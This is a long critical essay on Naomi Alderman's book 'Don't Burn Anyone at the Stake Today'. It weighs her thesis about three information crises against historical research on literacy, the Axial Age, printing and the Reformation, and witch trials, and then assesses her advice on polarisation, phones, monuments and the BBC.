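# Naomi Alderman's Don't Burn Anyone at the Stake Today: what the book argues about information crises

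## The book and its claim that there have been three information crises

Naomi Alderman's *Don't Burn Anyone at the Stake Today* (2025) is a short nonfiction book about what happens to people when a new technology suddenly gives them much more information. Alderman calls the long upheaval that follows an "information crisis" and counts three. The first followed the invention of writing, and the second followed the invention of the printing press. The third began with the spread of the world wide web in the late 1990s and is still going on. The title refers to the Reformation, the sixteenth-century break of Protestant churches from the Catholic Church, when Christians burned other Christians alive over doctrine. Alderman thinks readers who see the resemblance between that time and their own have a better chance of avoiding its cruelties.

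Alderman is a British novelist who wrote *The Power*, in which women acquire the ability to electrocute people, and *The Future* (2023), a satire on technology billionaires. She also writes games, including the running game *Zombies, Run!*, and has worked in technology start-ups for more than twenty years. The idea behind *Don't Burn Anyone at the Stake Today* first appeared in *The Future*. As The Stinging Fly's *Imagining the Future in Fiction* points out, a disaffected former chief executive in that novel blames four hundred years of war on the information overload that printing brought. The Irish Times' *The Strangers by Naomi Alderman* (2026) reviews a newer novel of hers, part science fiction and part memoir.

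### From radio series to book

Alderman first made the argument in five essays for BBC Radio 4, broadcast under the title *The Third Information Crisis* and starting on Monday 8 July 2024 with *The Most Useful Thing* (2024). Fig Tree, a Penguin imprint, published the book, *Don't Burn Anyone at the Stake Today* (2025), in hardback on 13 November 2025. The 176-page paperback followed on 7 May 2026. The series and the book are easy to confuse because they share a thesis and some titles.

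The US edition is due on 27 April 2027. Hachette first announced it as *The Third Information Crisis*, a 272-page hardback, and has since renamed it *How to Survive the Information Crisis*. The audiobook has the same ISBN under both titles, so they are the same book.

The British edition consists of eleven essays and an afterword. Canon Rob Esdaile, a Catholic parish priest who reviewed it for Independent Catholic News (Esdaile, in *Don't Burn Anyone At The Stake Today*), says the prose runs to only 130 pages. The first essay sets out the thesis, and the second, "the uli that never fades", is about writing. The third, "on forgetting, and the right to forget", is about permanent records, which mean that the foolish things people do when young now follow them through life and outlast them. Another essay, "The box-pew effect", is named after the enclosed seats that wealthy merchants bought in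 churches after the Reformation so that nobody would distract them from their prayers. Esdaile reports Alderman's argument that people online are similarly enclosed, each in a private frame of reference with no outside judge of what is true. Alderman gives the background in one of the radio essays. Printing let people form a private relationship with the Bible, and she argues that people who can look things up for themselves begin to trust themselves in a new way.

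The next chapters are "the rise in utter nonsense", "mapping the inner world" and "the idea of a library", which contrasts the public library with the endlessly scrolling feed. The essay on loneliness makes a point that recurs throughout the book, that each new medium makes people need their neighbours' knowledge less. After "a fast machine" there is a chapter of advice and a four-page ending called "a wonderful catastrophe". In the afterword, Alderman discusses the business interests that she mostly leaves out of the rest of the book. Andy Hedgecock complains in the Morning Star (Hedgecock, in *The Age of Information Crisis*) that the book has no notes, but the contents page lists notes and a bibliography. He also complains that it has no index, and the contents page does not list one.

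### What makes an era an information crisis

Alderman opens by saying that the most useful thing a person could know about their own life is the name of the era they are living through. Knowing that they were living in the Industrial Revolution would have given people a clue about which businesses might prosper, and knowing that later generations would call their time the Reign of Terror would have warned them of danger. People can resist their era, exploit it or try to retreat from it, but only if they know what it is.

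Historians usually name eras afterwards, when they know how things turned out, and a name given in advance would need that same knowledge to be useful. Calling the present an information crisis is therefore a prediction that it will follow the course of two earlier periods. Alderman more or less concedes this. She calls the book "a kind of speculative historical project" and says that she cannot know the future, only that the same patterns kept appearing the longer she looked.

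Each crisis follows roughly the same pattern, in which a new technology for recording and spreading information suddenly gives people access to far more of it. They discover how much they don't know and what their neighbours really think, before society has built the institutions to manage either. Great advances in knowledge come with a long period of instability. Alderman sees these crises as epochs, and tells anyone reading within a couple of decades of 2025 that the current one will last for the rest of their life.

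Alderman distinguishes between the mechanical and psychological changes that a technology brings. Mechanical changes let people do things faster, or do things they couldn't do before. For example, a scholar who doesn't have to memorise a long text has time to reflect on it, and writing, print, the internet and generative AI each speed up research. Alderman considers the psychological changes more important. They shape what people think, feel and are even able to perceive, and she holds that they are profound and irreversible.

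The mechanical half of this claim is hardly disputed. The psychological half matters more to the argument, because it would make the three periods alike for the people living through them, but it is much harder to show. The New York Review of Books grants that every technological revolution coincides with changes in what it means to be human, but adds that such changes "never correspond exactly with changes in technology". Many features of digital life were taking shape before the personal computer.

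The count of three is open to question too. The telegraph, the mass newspaper, radio and television all multiplied the information that reached ordinary people, and radio in particular aided some of the worst cruelties of the twentieth century. One could exclude broadcasting on the basis of a remark Alderman made to New Humanist. She dates the present crisis from the web, not from the internet that carries it, because the web is where people read one another's words and get annoyed by each other. Few people could reply to a radio broadcast, but few people in 1520 owned a press either, so the test would need refining to include printing and exclude broadcasting.

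### The first crisis: writing

Alderman makes her boldest claim about writing in *Uli That Never Fades*, the radio version of the second essay. She says that before writing there was, in a real sense, "no such thing as history". Uli is a plant dye with which Igbo women in Nigeria draw patterns on the skin. The title is close to a passage in Chinua Achebe's novel *No Longer at Ease* (1960), where an old man recalls that uli fades within weeks, that the elders used to speak of a kind that never faded, and that he has now seen it in the white man's court records. Historians of Africa would object to Alderman's claim as it stands. Jan Vansina spent a career showing how much of the past a careful scholar can recover from spoken tradition. But an oral society does lack a fixed version to check the latest telling against.

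Alderman argues that moving memory onto the page had a social consequence, an idea she credits to the American Jesuit scholar Walter Ong. In a society without writing, old people hold the knowledge of where to go in a flood and where to find food in the snow, so looking after them is self-interest. Once a page can hold the same knowledge, that reason weakens, and, as she explained in The New World's *Naomi Alderman*, societies have to develop norms and customs to make sure old people are still cared for. Confucian China, which was highly literate and made reverence for parents a central duty, could be a counter-example, or it could be an example of such a custom, written down and taught because necessity no longer enforced it. Her claim is hard to test because it fits both literate societies that neglect the old and those that make caring for them a duty.

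Writing also lets the dead speak in their own exact words, which Alderman finds "a bit weird". Karlin Lillington's Irish Times review, *Don't Burn Anyone at the Stake Today* (2025), reports her argument that readers get used to treating marks on a surface as if a person were present, and begin to confuse people with symbols. Esdaile quotes the related claim on which Alderman's account of cruelty depends, that those who learn to treat symbols as people find it easier to treat people as symbols.

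The last effect is quarrelling at a distance. In a Sumerian legend that Alderman retold to New Humanist, a king wants to argue with the lord of Aratta, but his messengers keep forgetting parts of his message, so he invents writing to insult his rival accurately. Conflict is far older than writing, as Alderman says, but writing adds anger towards people the writer has never met and quarrels over what a text means. The legend is no help as history, since the oldest tablets from Uruk, the king's city, mostly record goods and rations. It does show that the Sumerians themselves connected writing with disputes between people far apart.

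### Whether writing changed how people think

Alderman acknowledges that others drew these links before her, and credits Ong and the classicist Eric Havelock with the claim that writing, especially phonetic script, altered human consciousness. Their idea has had a revival. Thompson, in *The Obscure Media Theory That Explains '99% of Everything'*, describes it as a shift from an age when all information was spoken and all learning was social to one in which writing could fix words in place. Ong argues in *Orality and Literacy* (1982) that unwritten knowledge survives only if it is memorable, so oral cultures keep it in proverbs, formulas and stories, close to practical life. In his account, writing frees people from having to memorise knowledge, which leaves the mind free for definition, classification and abstract argument. Havelock had made a similar case for Greece in *Preface to Plato*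 (1963), reading Plato's hostility to the poets as an attack on an education that consisted of memorised verse.

Ong relied heavily on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria carried out in Central Asia in the early 1930s for evidence about living people. Luria told illiterate peasants that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears in Novaya Zemlya are. The peasants typically answered that they had seen a black bear and could not talk about places they had never been. When asked which of a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log did not belong, they tended to keep the log, because the tools were no use without it. People with a little education answered more as Luria expected.

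But those people had also been to school. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling. They studied the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script and learn it at home from friends and relatives. Scribner and Cole compared Vai who could read only this script with Vai who could not read and with others who had attended school. Literacy alone did not improve abstract reasoning in general. It improved particular skills related to how people used it, such as giving the clear instructions a letter requires. Schooling, rather than literacy, made people better at explaining their reasoning. The anthropologist Ruth Finnegan, who worked among the Limba of Sierra Leone, objected that people without writing reflect on language and ideas perfectly well. Brian Street argued that literacy's effect on a society depends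 on who teaches it and for what purpose.

Ong answered part of this criticism by saying that he was tracing how changes in media and changes in thought go together, not claiming that media explain everything. That is a fair defence, but it gives up the simple causal explanation that makes the theory attractive to apply to the present. The Vai study is consistent with a moderate version of Alderman's claim, that writing, along with the schools, courts and churches people build around it, changes what a society can know and how its members deal with each other. The stronger claim that the technology itself remakes the mind does not have good support.

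Some of Alderman's own remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea of an irreversible change. Several commentators, whom The Drift discusses with little sympathy, fear that screens are undoing what Ong described and returning people to orality. Alderman rejects this in her interview with New Humanist, arguing that people in an oral culture can talk only to those physically present, and that a podcast does not bring that back. Yet in the same answer she compares reading long texts to physical exercise, which daily life once supplied and people must now choose to do. If the literate mind needs such deliberate practice, part of the change can be lost.

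### Whether there was one Axial Age

Alderman argues that the first crisis also brought a great reward, the Axial Age. The philosopher Karl Jaspers introduced the label in 1949 for the period between about 800 and 200 BCE, when Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the Greek philosophers all lived. (The Irish Times adds Jesus and Mohammed, who lived after this period.) Alderman describes it as the time when people became able to think about thinking, and adopts the Egyptologist Jan Assmann's suggestion that it was a "media event", impossible without writing. She reasons that there must have been wise teachers throughout the 300,000 years or so of *Homo sapiens*, but that their thoughts died soon after them. Only in the last 3,000 years could people read the words of a teacher they had never met and become followers.

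One difficulty with Alderman's argument is that writing is about 5,000 years old, more than two thousand years older than the effect she attributes to it. Her emphasis on phonetic script shortens the gap, since alphabets are much newer than cuneiform, but it excludes Confucius, because readers can't sound out Chinese script in the way she describes. The Buddha is harder still to fit, because his followers passed on his teaching by organised recitation. Buddhist tradition holds that monks in Sri Lanka first wrote down the canon in the first century BCE, some three or four hundred years after his death. Zoroastrian priests preserved their scriptures by memory for far longer. Both religions spread without books to people who had never met the founder.

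Assmann, who gives Alderman her link between writing and the Axial Age, saw this problem and doubted that there was such an age. In "Cultural Memory and the Myth of the Axial Age" (2012), he argued that the point at which communities fixed certain texts as canonical and began to interpret them mattered more than the lifetimes of the great teachers. If one insists on a single period for that change, he suggested, it fell between roughly 200 BCE and 200 CE, which begins about where Jaspers's period ends.

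The historian Diarmaid MacCulloch, whom Alderman cites on printing, has also criticised the idea of the Axial Age, calling it "a baggy monster" that bundles together very different civilisations, most of which had little contact with one another. Daniel Mullins, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 against a large database of past societies, and found that supposedly axial traits had appeared in parts of Africa and Eurasia hundreds and sometimes thousands of years earlier. Nicolas Baumard and colleagues (2015) accept that something new happened in the period but attribute it to rising affluence, which would give writing a smaller role. Defenders such as the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt have tended to concede the point about dates and to speak of axial civilisations in the plural, treating the change as a type of breakthrough that different societies could make at different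 times.

Alderman could accept most of that without much damage to her argument, which requires that writing helped ideas to outlive their authors and travel. It did, whether or not the results arrived together. She gives less evidence for the other half of the pattern. She writes that the first crisis made possible new kinds of warfare, over beliefs and the interpretation of texts as much as over land, but her opening chapter names no such war. The best candidate for a cruelty of that kind may be the order by China's first emperor in 213 BCE to burn the books of rival schools, but historians disagree about how far his officials carried it out. She has to turn to the age of print to find killing over the meaning of a text on an undisputed scale.

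## How more information is said to lead to cruelty, and whether the Reformation shows it

Alderman's argument that the printing press led to people being burned at the stake depends on a chain of causes, most of which are feelings. The chain starts with more information than institutions can manage. Alderman writes that anyone born in the 1990s or earlier can now reach orders of magnitude more information in a day than when they started secondary school, and she suggests that this makes people anxious and angry. They may repeat online an idea they have often heard among friends and have fifty better-informed strangers call it stupid or prejudiced. Finding out what friends and relatives really think can also unsettle them. Alderman allows that being corrected may do them good, but people who no longer know whom to trust feel isolated and frightened.

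Frightened people can then stop seeing their opponents as people. Alderman told New Humanist that cruelty comes from treating another human being as a symbol, and that it is very easy to throw a stone in a crowd that is already throwing them. A demand for purity also encourages cruelty, an idea she says she "stole" from Tom Holland and Dominic Sandbrook, who present the podcast *The Rest Is History*. Both sides of a dispute want to return to a pure origin and remove whatever has since corrupted it. In education, a right-winger wants to go back to Shakespeare and the Bible, while a left-winger wants to rid the curriculum of colonialism. The Protestant reformers similarly wanted to return to scripture and remove what they thought the Church had added. Alderman argues that people who cannot tolerate things that conflict with their values will eventually commit atrocities.

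Alderman's account ends more hopefully, with the fighting giving way to a new framework for living with the new knowledge. After printing, that framework was the scientific method. Asked whether the present crisis needs another, Alderman replied that nobody has improved on science for finding out about the physical world. She expects the change this time to be a wider circle of people who count as "us". She guesses that humans, as a species of hunter-gatherers, might have been limited to groups of a few hundred, perhaps a thousand, but they have already gone far beyond that. People can now watch live video from a stranger's street, and simultaneous translation is close. Once people watch such video, she thinks, they will find it harder to justify some countries being rich and others poor.

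### The neighbour and Uncle Bob

Alderman's main example for the middle of the chain is an imaginary Uncle Bob, whose relatives were fond of him before they read his Facebook posts. She compares their discovery to learning, in Reformation Europe, that your next-door neighbour had a very different idea about whether the bread and wine of the Eucharist were really the body and blood of Christ. She writes that this "probably" felt much the same.

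Before 1517, two neighbours in a German town would have gone to the same Mass and had little reason to compare their theories of it. Suppose a pamphlet then reaches the town. Jared Rubin's *Printing and Protestants* (2012) describes such pamphlets as generally about eight pages long, cheap, easy to hide and suitable for reading aloud. One neighbour hears it and stops believing that the priest changes the bread, so he doesn't kneel when the consecrated host passes in procession. The other neighbour had thought him a decent man and now wonders what else he believes. Something similar happens to Uncle Bob's relatives when they read his posts. They used to know him in many ways, as a good cook or a bad driver, and now they think of him only in terms of one opinion.

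Facebook shows the family what Bob thinks, whereas the neighbour learned from the pamphlet what Luther or another reformer thought and revealed his own view through his conduct. Printing gave people new things to disagree about more than it exposed disagreements they already had, so this step in the argument fits the web better than the press. The stakes also differ. Bob's relatives can mute him, but many people in the sixteenth century believed that heresy could damn anyone who caught it and bring God's punishment on the whole town.

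Quarrels over the Eucharist did not usually end in killing either. Anger at neighbours was common, but it led to deaths only when a court, an army or a crowd became involved. The historian Benjamin Kaplan shows in *Divided by Faith* (2007) how often Catholics and Protestants found ways to live side by side. Dutch Catholics worshipped in "hidden" churches that everybody knew about, and in some German towns the two groups took turns using the same building.

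### What counts as burning someone at the stake

Alderman uses "burning at the stake" as shorthand for things people do during a doctrinal dispute that completely contradict the values they otherwise claim to hold. The perpetrators turn a living person into a symbol, which they can then treat with extreme cruelty to make a point. She says there is never a good enough reason to do this. She doesn't include criticising someone's views in mature debate or protesting against government policies.

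Alderman's definition is looser in interviews. She told New Humanist that it covers anything that would make you feel ashamed afterwards, and mentioned people whom online shaming had driven to suicide. She told The New World that getting an American fired is serious because it usually means taking away their healthcare. These are real harms, but shame is a much lower bar than extreme cruelty, since someone could feel ashamed of a sharp remark at dinner.

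Karlin Lillington raises this difficulty in The Irish Times. She thinks the phrase risks trivialising the horror of the actual burnings or overstating some of today's grievances, though she finds it works as a vivid caution. Alderman does try to keep the horror in view by quoting Virginia Rounding's history of the burnings at Smithfield in London, where a victim might take an hour to die on a rainy day. Even so, Lillington's own closing joke supports her worry, as she hopes that Alderman will burn "a few deserving corporations and tech billionaires" in a future book.

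The part of the definition about betraying one's own values has a different problem. Alderman finds it shocking that people who claimed to follow Jesus, who told them to love one another, could burn each other. But as Brad Gregory argues in *Salvation at Stake* (1999), the magistrates and churchmen who executed heretics generally thought they were doing their duty. If heresy sends souls to hell, tolerating it is cruel to everyone who might hear it. So a judge could sincerely have believed that a burning was consistent with his values.

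James Ball raised a similar objection when he interviewed Alderman for The New World, saying that everyone will assume only their enemies burn people. She replied that being on the right side depends less on your opinions than on "what you do or refuse to do in service of those opinions". This is a better test than the one in her definition because it rules out the act whatever the person committing it believes. Sebastian Castellio, a Protestant scholar in Basel, made the same argument against Calvin in the 1550s, when he wrote that to kill a man is not to defend a doctrine but to kill a man.

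### Servetus and Ramus

Castellio was writing about Michael Servetus, the first of Alderman's two cases. Servetus was a Spanish physician and scholar, and the first European to describe correctly how blood passes through the lungs. Geneva burned him for heresy in 1553. Alderman says this happened after Luther and Calvin had condemned him. This is misleading about Luther, who died in 1546 and had no part in the trial, but it is defensible if she means that he condemned Servetus's doctrine. Luther did object to Servetus's first book against the doctrine of the Trinity, published in 1531. Calvin played a large part in the trial. He had Servetus arrested and supported the death penalty, although he asked for beheading instead of burning. The city council passed the sentence.

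Printing did play a part in the case. Servetus had his last book, *The Restoration of Christianity*, secretly printed earlier that year, and it gave his accusers much of their evidence. The same book contains the passage about the lungs, in the middle of the theology. Catholic authorities in France had already condemned him to death for the book and, since he had escaped, burned him in effigy.

Peter Ramus, whom Alderman calls one of her heroes, was a French educational reformer who held that a textbook should move from the simple to the complex. He was also a Protestant, and she writes that a mob killed him in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre in Paris in 1572. He was indeed murdered, in his college on the third day of the massacre. Some contemporaries accused a rival professor, Jacques Charpentier, of sending the killers, and historians have never settled whether he did. The massacre began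 with a decision at the French court to kill the Protestant leaders who had come to Paris for a royal wedding, and crowds then killed many more Protestants.

The crowds' behavior fits Alderman's psychological account well. In "The Rites of Violence" (1973), Natalie Zemon Davis studied religious riots in sixteenth-century France and found that Catholic crowds treated Protestants as a source of pollution in the community. Rioters threw bodies into rivers and burned houses as if cleaning the town, and they humiliated their victims in ways that made them seem less than human. This is the best historical support for the links from symbols and purity to cruelty, but it doesn't show that an excess of information made the rioters behave this way.

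### Whether printing produced the Reformation

Alderman calls the connection between the press and the Reformation well known, and cites historians who support it. But Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, in their classic history of the book, called it "ridiculous" to suppose that the Reformation was the child of the printing press. Cities with presses also tended to be large and well connected, and might have turned Protestant for those reasons anyway.

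To separate the two, Rubin collected data on cities across western and central Europe, recording which had a press by 1500 and which were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In the raw figures, cities with a press were if anything less likely to turn Protestant. After he controlled for size, universities, bishops, trade and distance from the reformers' home cities, cities with an early press were 9 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560 and 11 points more likely by 1600.

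These figures could still mislead, because the Church was one of the printers' best customers and presses clustered where it was strong. So Rubin used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, as an instrument. Printing spread outwards from Mainz because Gutenberg's associates kept the technique of casting type to themselves. If being close to Mainz affected a city's religion only by making a press more likely, then comparing near and distant cities isolates the effect of the press. Rubin estimated this way that an early press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant in 1530, 44 points in 1560 and 29 points in 1600. The published version, Rubin (2014), reports an effect of at least 29 points by 1600.

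That is a large effect, but most of it depends on the assumption about Mainz, which nobody can test directly. Rubin doesn't claim that printing was the only cause, and notes that the Ottoman threat to central Europe also pushed the pope and the emperor into concessions to the reformers. He also measures conversion, not violence. Many of the cities he counts changed religion when preachers won over the congregation or the council.

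In *New media and competition* (2019), Jeremiah Dittmar and Skipper Seabold studied competition among printers, using records of books and pamphlets printed between 1454 and 1600. They classified religious works as Protestant or Catholic by their language, and found that Protestant ideas spread most in cities where several firms were already competing when Luther circulated his theses in 1517. To check that competition was the cause, they used the deaths of printers, which broke up local cartels and let newcomers in at more or less random moments. In their summary for LSE, they report that one extra firm in a city cut book prices by a quarter, and they think competition explains changes people usually credit to the technology alone. This complicates Alderman's argument, since she leaves business interests mostly to her afterword. If the structure of the printing trade had this much influence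 on which ideas spread, the amount of information is only part of the explanation.

The German evidence may not apply to the rest of Europe either. Pettegree and Hall, in *Reformation and the Book*, accept that print was crucial in Luther's first years but doubt that the same model holds elsewhere.

Historians disagree about what print changed. Elizabeth Eisenstein, whom Alderman cites, argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that print made texts fixed. Scholars in different cities could work from the same page, correct its mistakes and build on it, which nobody could do reliably when every manuscript copy introduced new errors. Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were far less dependable than that. Pirates reprinted them carelessly. One of his examples, which History News Network repeats, is a pirated *Hamlet* in which the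 prince says "To be or not to be, Aye, there's the point". In his view, readers came to trust print only because printers, booksellers and learned societies spent generations making it trustworthy. Kirkus Reviews found his book learned but "exaggeratedly contentious".

Johns's account challenges the claim that a technology changes people by itself, but it supports another part of Alderman's argument. If people had to make print reliable, then for a long time they had printed books but no good way of knowing which to believe, which is roughly what she means by a crisis.

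### Whether printing led to killing

Alderman concedes that burning at the stake is far older than the press. Hedgecock, in the Morning Star, is less careful and lists it among the harms that the earlier crises caused. The authorities at Constance burned the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus in 1415, a generation before Gutenberg. Books were still copied by hand when his followers fought about fifteen years of war, partly over whether ordinary worshippers should receive the wine at communion as well as the bread.

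East Asia had printing without anything like the Reformation or its wars of religion. The Chinese were printing whole books by the ninth century and had movable type in the eleventh, and Koreans were printing with metal type by 1377. Alderman could answer that her second crisis is about Gutenberg's press, which was faster and suited an alphabet. But then the cause would be printing combined with conditions peculiar to Europe, including a single Church that claimed authority over everyone and rulers with reasons to break it.

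Some of those reasons were financial. *Religious Competition and Reallocation* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2018) found that secular authorities acquired enormous wealth from the monasteries that closed during the Reformation. Rulers also did much of the killing. According to a figure Rubin quotes, the Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants in the Low Countries between 1523 and 1555. These were deliberate executions by a government defending its authority, and a theory about overwhelmed and anxious readers doesn't explain them well.

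Alderman adds that trying to get rid of all other opinions never works, since there are still both Catholics and Protestants, but unfortunately it sometimes does. In *Witch Trials* (2017), the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ describe the Church's violent suppression of medieval dissenters, including the Cathars of southern France, as highly effective, and say that inquisitions later kept Spain, Italy and Portugal Catholic. The moral case against persecution is stronger without the claim that it always fails.

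Her hopeful ending calls for similar caution. Catholics and Protestants in the Holy Roman Empire stopped fighting largely because they were exhausted and because the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religion of each territory in 1648, after which a prince gained little by converting his neighbours' land. The circle of "us" may have widened later. Lynn Hunt argues in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that eighteenth-century novels taught readers to feel for people unlike themselves, and so helped turn opinion against torture. But the Atlantic slave trade reached its height in the same century and among the same reading public.

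### The witch trials

Ball takes Alderman's title as an obvious reference to witch trials, and connects the trials to printing through the *Malleus Maleficarum*, the German inquisitor Heinrich Kramer's guide to finding and convicting witches. But when Alderman explains the phrase in her opening essay, the victims she describes are heretics. Witches were not usually parties to a doctrinal dispute, though they are as clear a case as any of people being turned into symbols.

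The witch trials may still be better evidence for her than the burning of heretics, because printing came before the worst of the trials. Between 900 and 1400 the Church would hardly admit that witches existed. Kramer published his book in Speyer in 1487, and thirteen more editions had appeared by 1520. Leeson and Russ estimate that at least 80,000 people were tried for witchcraft between about 1520 and 1700, and that about half of them were executed.

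Sociologists have since tested the link on 553 central European cities between 1400 and 1650, about a quarter of which held trials. A city was more likely to hold its first trial when printers had recently issued more editions of the *Malleus*. The odds were about 30 per cent higher after three editions in the previous ten years than after roughly one. But cities near where the book was printed were no more likely to hold trials than distant ones, so the result depends on timing alone, and anything else that rose and fell in the same decades could have contributed. Trials in nearby towns and strong trading connections mattered too, which suggests that magistrates learned from one another as well as from Kramer.

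Leeson and Russ argue instead that Catholic and Protestant churches competed for followers, and that trying witches advertised a church's power to protect people from Satan. They compared records of more than 43,000 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries with over 400 battles between Catholics and Protestants, and found that each additional battle was associated with about 8 per cent more people on trial. More than half the trials took place within 300 miles of Strasbourg, where the two churches competed closely. Spain and Italy, which had plenty of presses but little religious competition, largely avoided witch trials. The study of 553 cities only partly supports this explanation, since battles in general were associated with more first trials, but battles close to a city were associated with fewer.

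The explanations are compatible. Magistrates could learn how to hunt witches from a printed manual, and rivalry between churches could give them a reason to do it. In that case, printing was dangerous where people already had something to gain from persecution.

### How much three cases can support

Of Alderman's three cases, the Reformation has to support most of the argument, because the present crisis has not finished and there is little evidence of cruelty during the crisis of writing. Alderman also chose her cases because they resembled the present. A fairer test would start with every great expansion of information, including East Asian printing and the telegraph, and count how often mass cruelty followed. It would also count the wars of religion that broke out without such an expansion, such as the war in Bohemia.

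Alicia Wanless, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, has found a similar cycle in other conflicts. In a podcast conversation, *Why Information Refuses to Be Controlled* (Bateman and Wanless, 2025), she says that technologies that speed up the making and spreading of information tend to bring a period of "pollution and new ideas", followed by a struggle between rival views. Her examples include the pamphlets that circulated under Charles I, who had some pamphleteers' ears cut off, and the novels for and against slavery that preceded the American Civil War. She arrived at the pattern by another route, which gives it some support. But she too began with wars, and she warns that people leap to big conclusions about causation because they don't understand how the whole system works.

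The timing is also weak evidence that printing led to the violence. Luther's theses came nearly seventy years after Gutenberg's press, war between Catholic and Protestant princes in Germany almost a century after it, and the English Civil War almost two centuries after it. Europe had so many wars that almost any invention would have been followed by one in that time. The Reformation does show that a new medium can help a quarrel spread beyond the control of authorities who would once have contained it, and that the result can be terrible when rulers and churches see an advantage in killing. But Alderman's forecast that things will get worse before they get better depends on the Reformation being typical, which one well-documented case can't establish.

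## The advice for living through polarisation, and how the book was received

Alderman's advice depends less on the comparison with the Reformation than her forecast does, since there are good reasons to treat people decently in a dispute whether or not worse is coming. She told New Humanist that nobody can stop all of the present "wars of reformation", but that anyone can help shorten them by leaving the crowd around the stake. Most of her suggestions are in the tenth essay, "all right, but what am I supposed to do about all this?", which takes up about fifteen pages and covers personal habits and legislation. The rest come from other essays and interviews.

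### Friends and strangers

Alderman advises keeping friends who disagree with you. Lillington reports that Alderman said on Bluesky that the passage on friendship was the most important to her. Her example is a friend of her own with whom, according to a reader on Goodreads, she has disagreed about a heated culture-war issue for eight years. Evidently neither has changed the other's mind, and they are still friends.

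In Alderman's account, cruelty starts with people who feel isolated and frightened, and a friendship that survives an argument makes them less so. Another Goodreads reader quotes her as saying that treating people well despite disagreement is "how we stop ourselves from becoming lonely, isolated and afraid". Staying friends also makes it harder to turn the friend into a symbol. Uncle Bob's relatives let one opinion crowd out everything else they knew about him, but after eight years Alderman presumably knows her friend too well to do the same.

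An experiment by Erik Santoro and David Broockman (2022) suggests that the friendship has to be about more than the dispute. They paired American Democrats and Republicans for a video call. People who described their perfect day to each other felt much warmer towards the other party afterwards, unlike people who discussed their political disagreements, but most of that warmth had gone three months later. Friends can keep having personal conversations like these, which strangers on the internet rarely have.

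In her newsletter, *Whatever Works*, Alderman published a post on preserving friendships the day before the book came out. She makes the advice conditional in the subtitle, telling readers to try "if you can, and they're committed to it too".

Alderman tries to remember that strangers are people, including politicians and the royal family. She expects to fail sometimes, forgive herself and carry on. When someone online seems hostile, she often gives them a chance to say they didn't mean to be by replying: "You're sounding quite aggressive. Is that what you intended?" She does this because, as she told New Humanist, people have not yet developed the social norms for making sure that they are expressing what they mean. She mentions the old Twitter joke in which one person says they love pancakes and another concludes that they must hate waffles.

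Kevin Munger, a political scientist, tested something similar in 2017. He had automated accounts reply to white men on Twitter who had used a racist slur against other users, telling them that such language hurts real people. The men used the slur less afterwards if the account seemed to belong to a white man with many followers. The same words from other accounts had little effect. So a well-known novelist may get better results with her question than most of her readers would.

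### Phones, long books and old statues

Alderman has two smartphones and decides each time which to take. One has all her apps, and the other has maps and *The New Yorker* but no email. She is also interested in a device called a brick, which blocks many of a phone's apps when touched to the phone. Alderman, who left Orthodox Judaism through writing her first novel, told New Humanist that she finds the smartphone more addictive than the religion. She thinks a religion that has lasted for hundreds of generations must have given its followers some benefit, whatever harm it also does, whereas nobody has tested the smartphone for nearly as long.

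Some evidence supports the advice about a second phone. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to install an app that blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks but still allowed calls and texts. On average, their attention, mental health and satisfaction with life improved. However, only about a quarter kept the block on for most of the fortnight, which rather supports Alderman's point about addiction.

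Alderman bases her advice to read long texts on a comparison with physical exercise. By long texts she means pieces of more than about 30,000 words, in which readers have to keep track of an argument or remember characters. She thinks people who deliberately read such texts for hours a day will be able to do more with their brains. She adds that other people's lack of physical exercise doesn't harm her, but in a democracy it does harm her if they neglect their brains and vote for "the most stupid, objectionable things". That is quite a contemptuous way to describe voters in a case for treating opponents as people, and she offers no evidence that people who read long books vote better. She applies the advice to herself in *Naomi Alderman's diary*, a column for Prospect in October 2026, where she admits to reading less and with less pleasure than she used to. Her remedy is a "couch-to-5K programme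 for reading", named after the running plan for beginners, and she may turn it into a club whose members choose their own books.

Alderman's last piece of personal advice is to explain offensive monuments instead of destroying them. The wars of the Reformation destroyed many statues, and she thinks people need practice in tolerating things that conflict with their values. Her example is a medieval carving on a church in Wittenberg showing rabbis suckling from a pig. She would keep it and add either a plaque explaining why it is hateful or a statue of a famous Jewish citizen of the town. In Britain, she would accept moving a statue to a museum that explained its context.

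Wittenberg has already tried this. The carving is on the town church, where Luther preached. Alderman mistakenly places it on the Castle Church, which has the famous door. In 1988 the parish set a memorial into the ground beneath the carving. When a Jewish man sued to have the carving taken down, Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2022 that it could stay because the memorial and an information panel had changed its meaning enough. He thought the carving was still an insult, whatever stood beside it.

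The idea that removing monuments leads to atrocities is also doubtful. Zurich's council had the images removed from the city's churches in an orderly way in 1524, and in 1527 it drowned Felix Manz for practising adult baptism. The council's desire to control religion in the city would explain both decisions, even though they look like the progression Alderman fears.

### The BBC, the library and a checked internet

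Alderman's advice on institutions begins with protecting those that already work. She writes that the Reformation destroyed many that had been doing their job at least adequately. In "the rise in utter nonsense" she therefore asks which large, well-meaning and sometimes failing associations a ruler might want to break up because they offer an alternative source of authority. She answers, in a passage Esdaile quotes, "I think in the UK it's the BBC."

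The question was timely because the BBC's director-general and its head of news resigned on 9 November 2025, four days before the book was published, over a programme that had misleadingly edited a speech by Donald Trump. Prospect's *'Trump is a grifter. The BBC must not pay him a dime'* (2025) describes a broadcaster under attack from powerful enemies at home and abroad. On 10 November Alderman published a post on why the BBC needs defending even when it does things "that you think are outright terrible". She argues that failures like this edit do not justify losing the institution.

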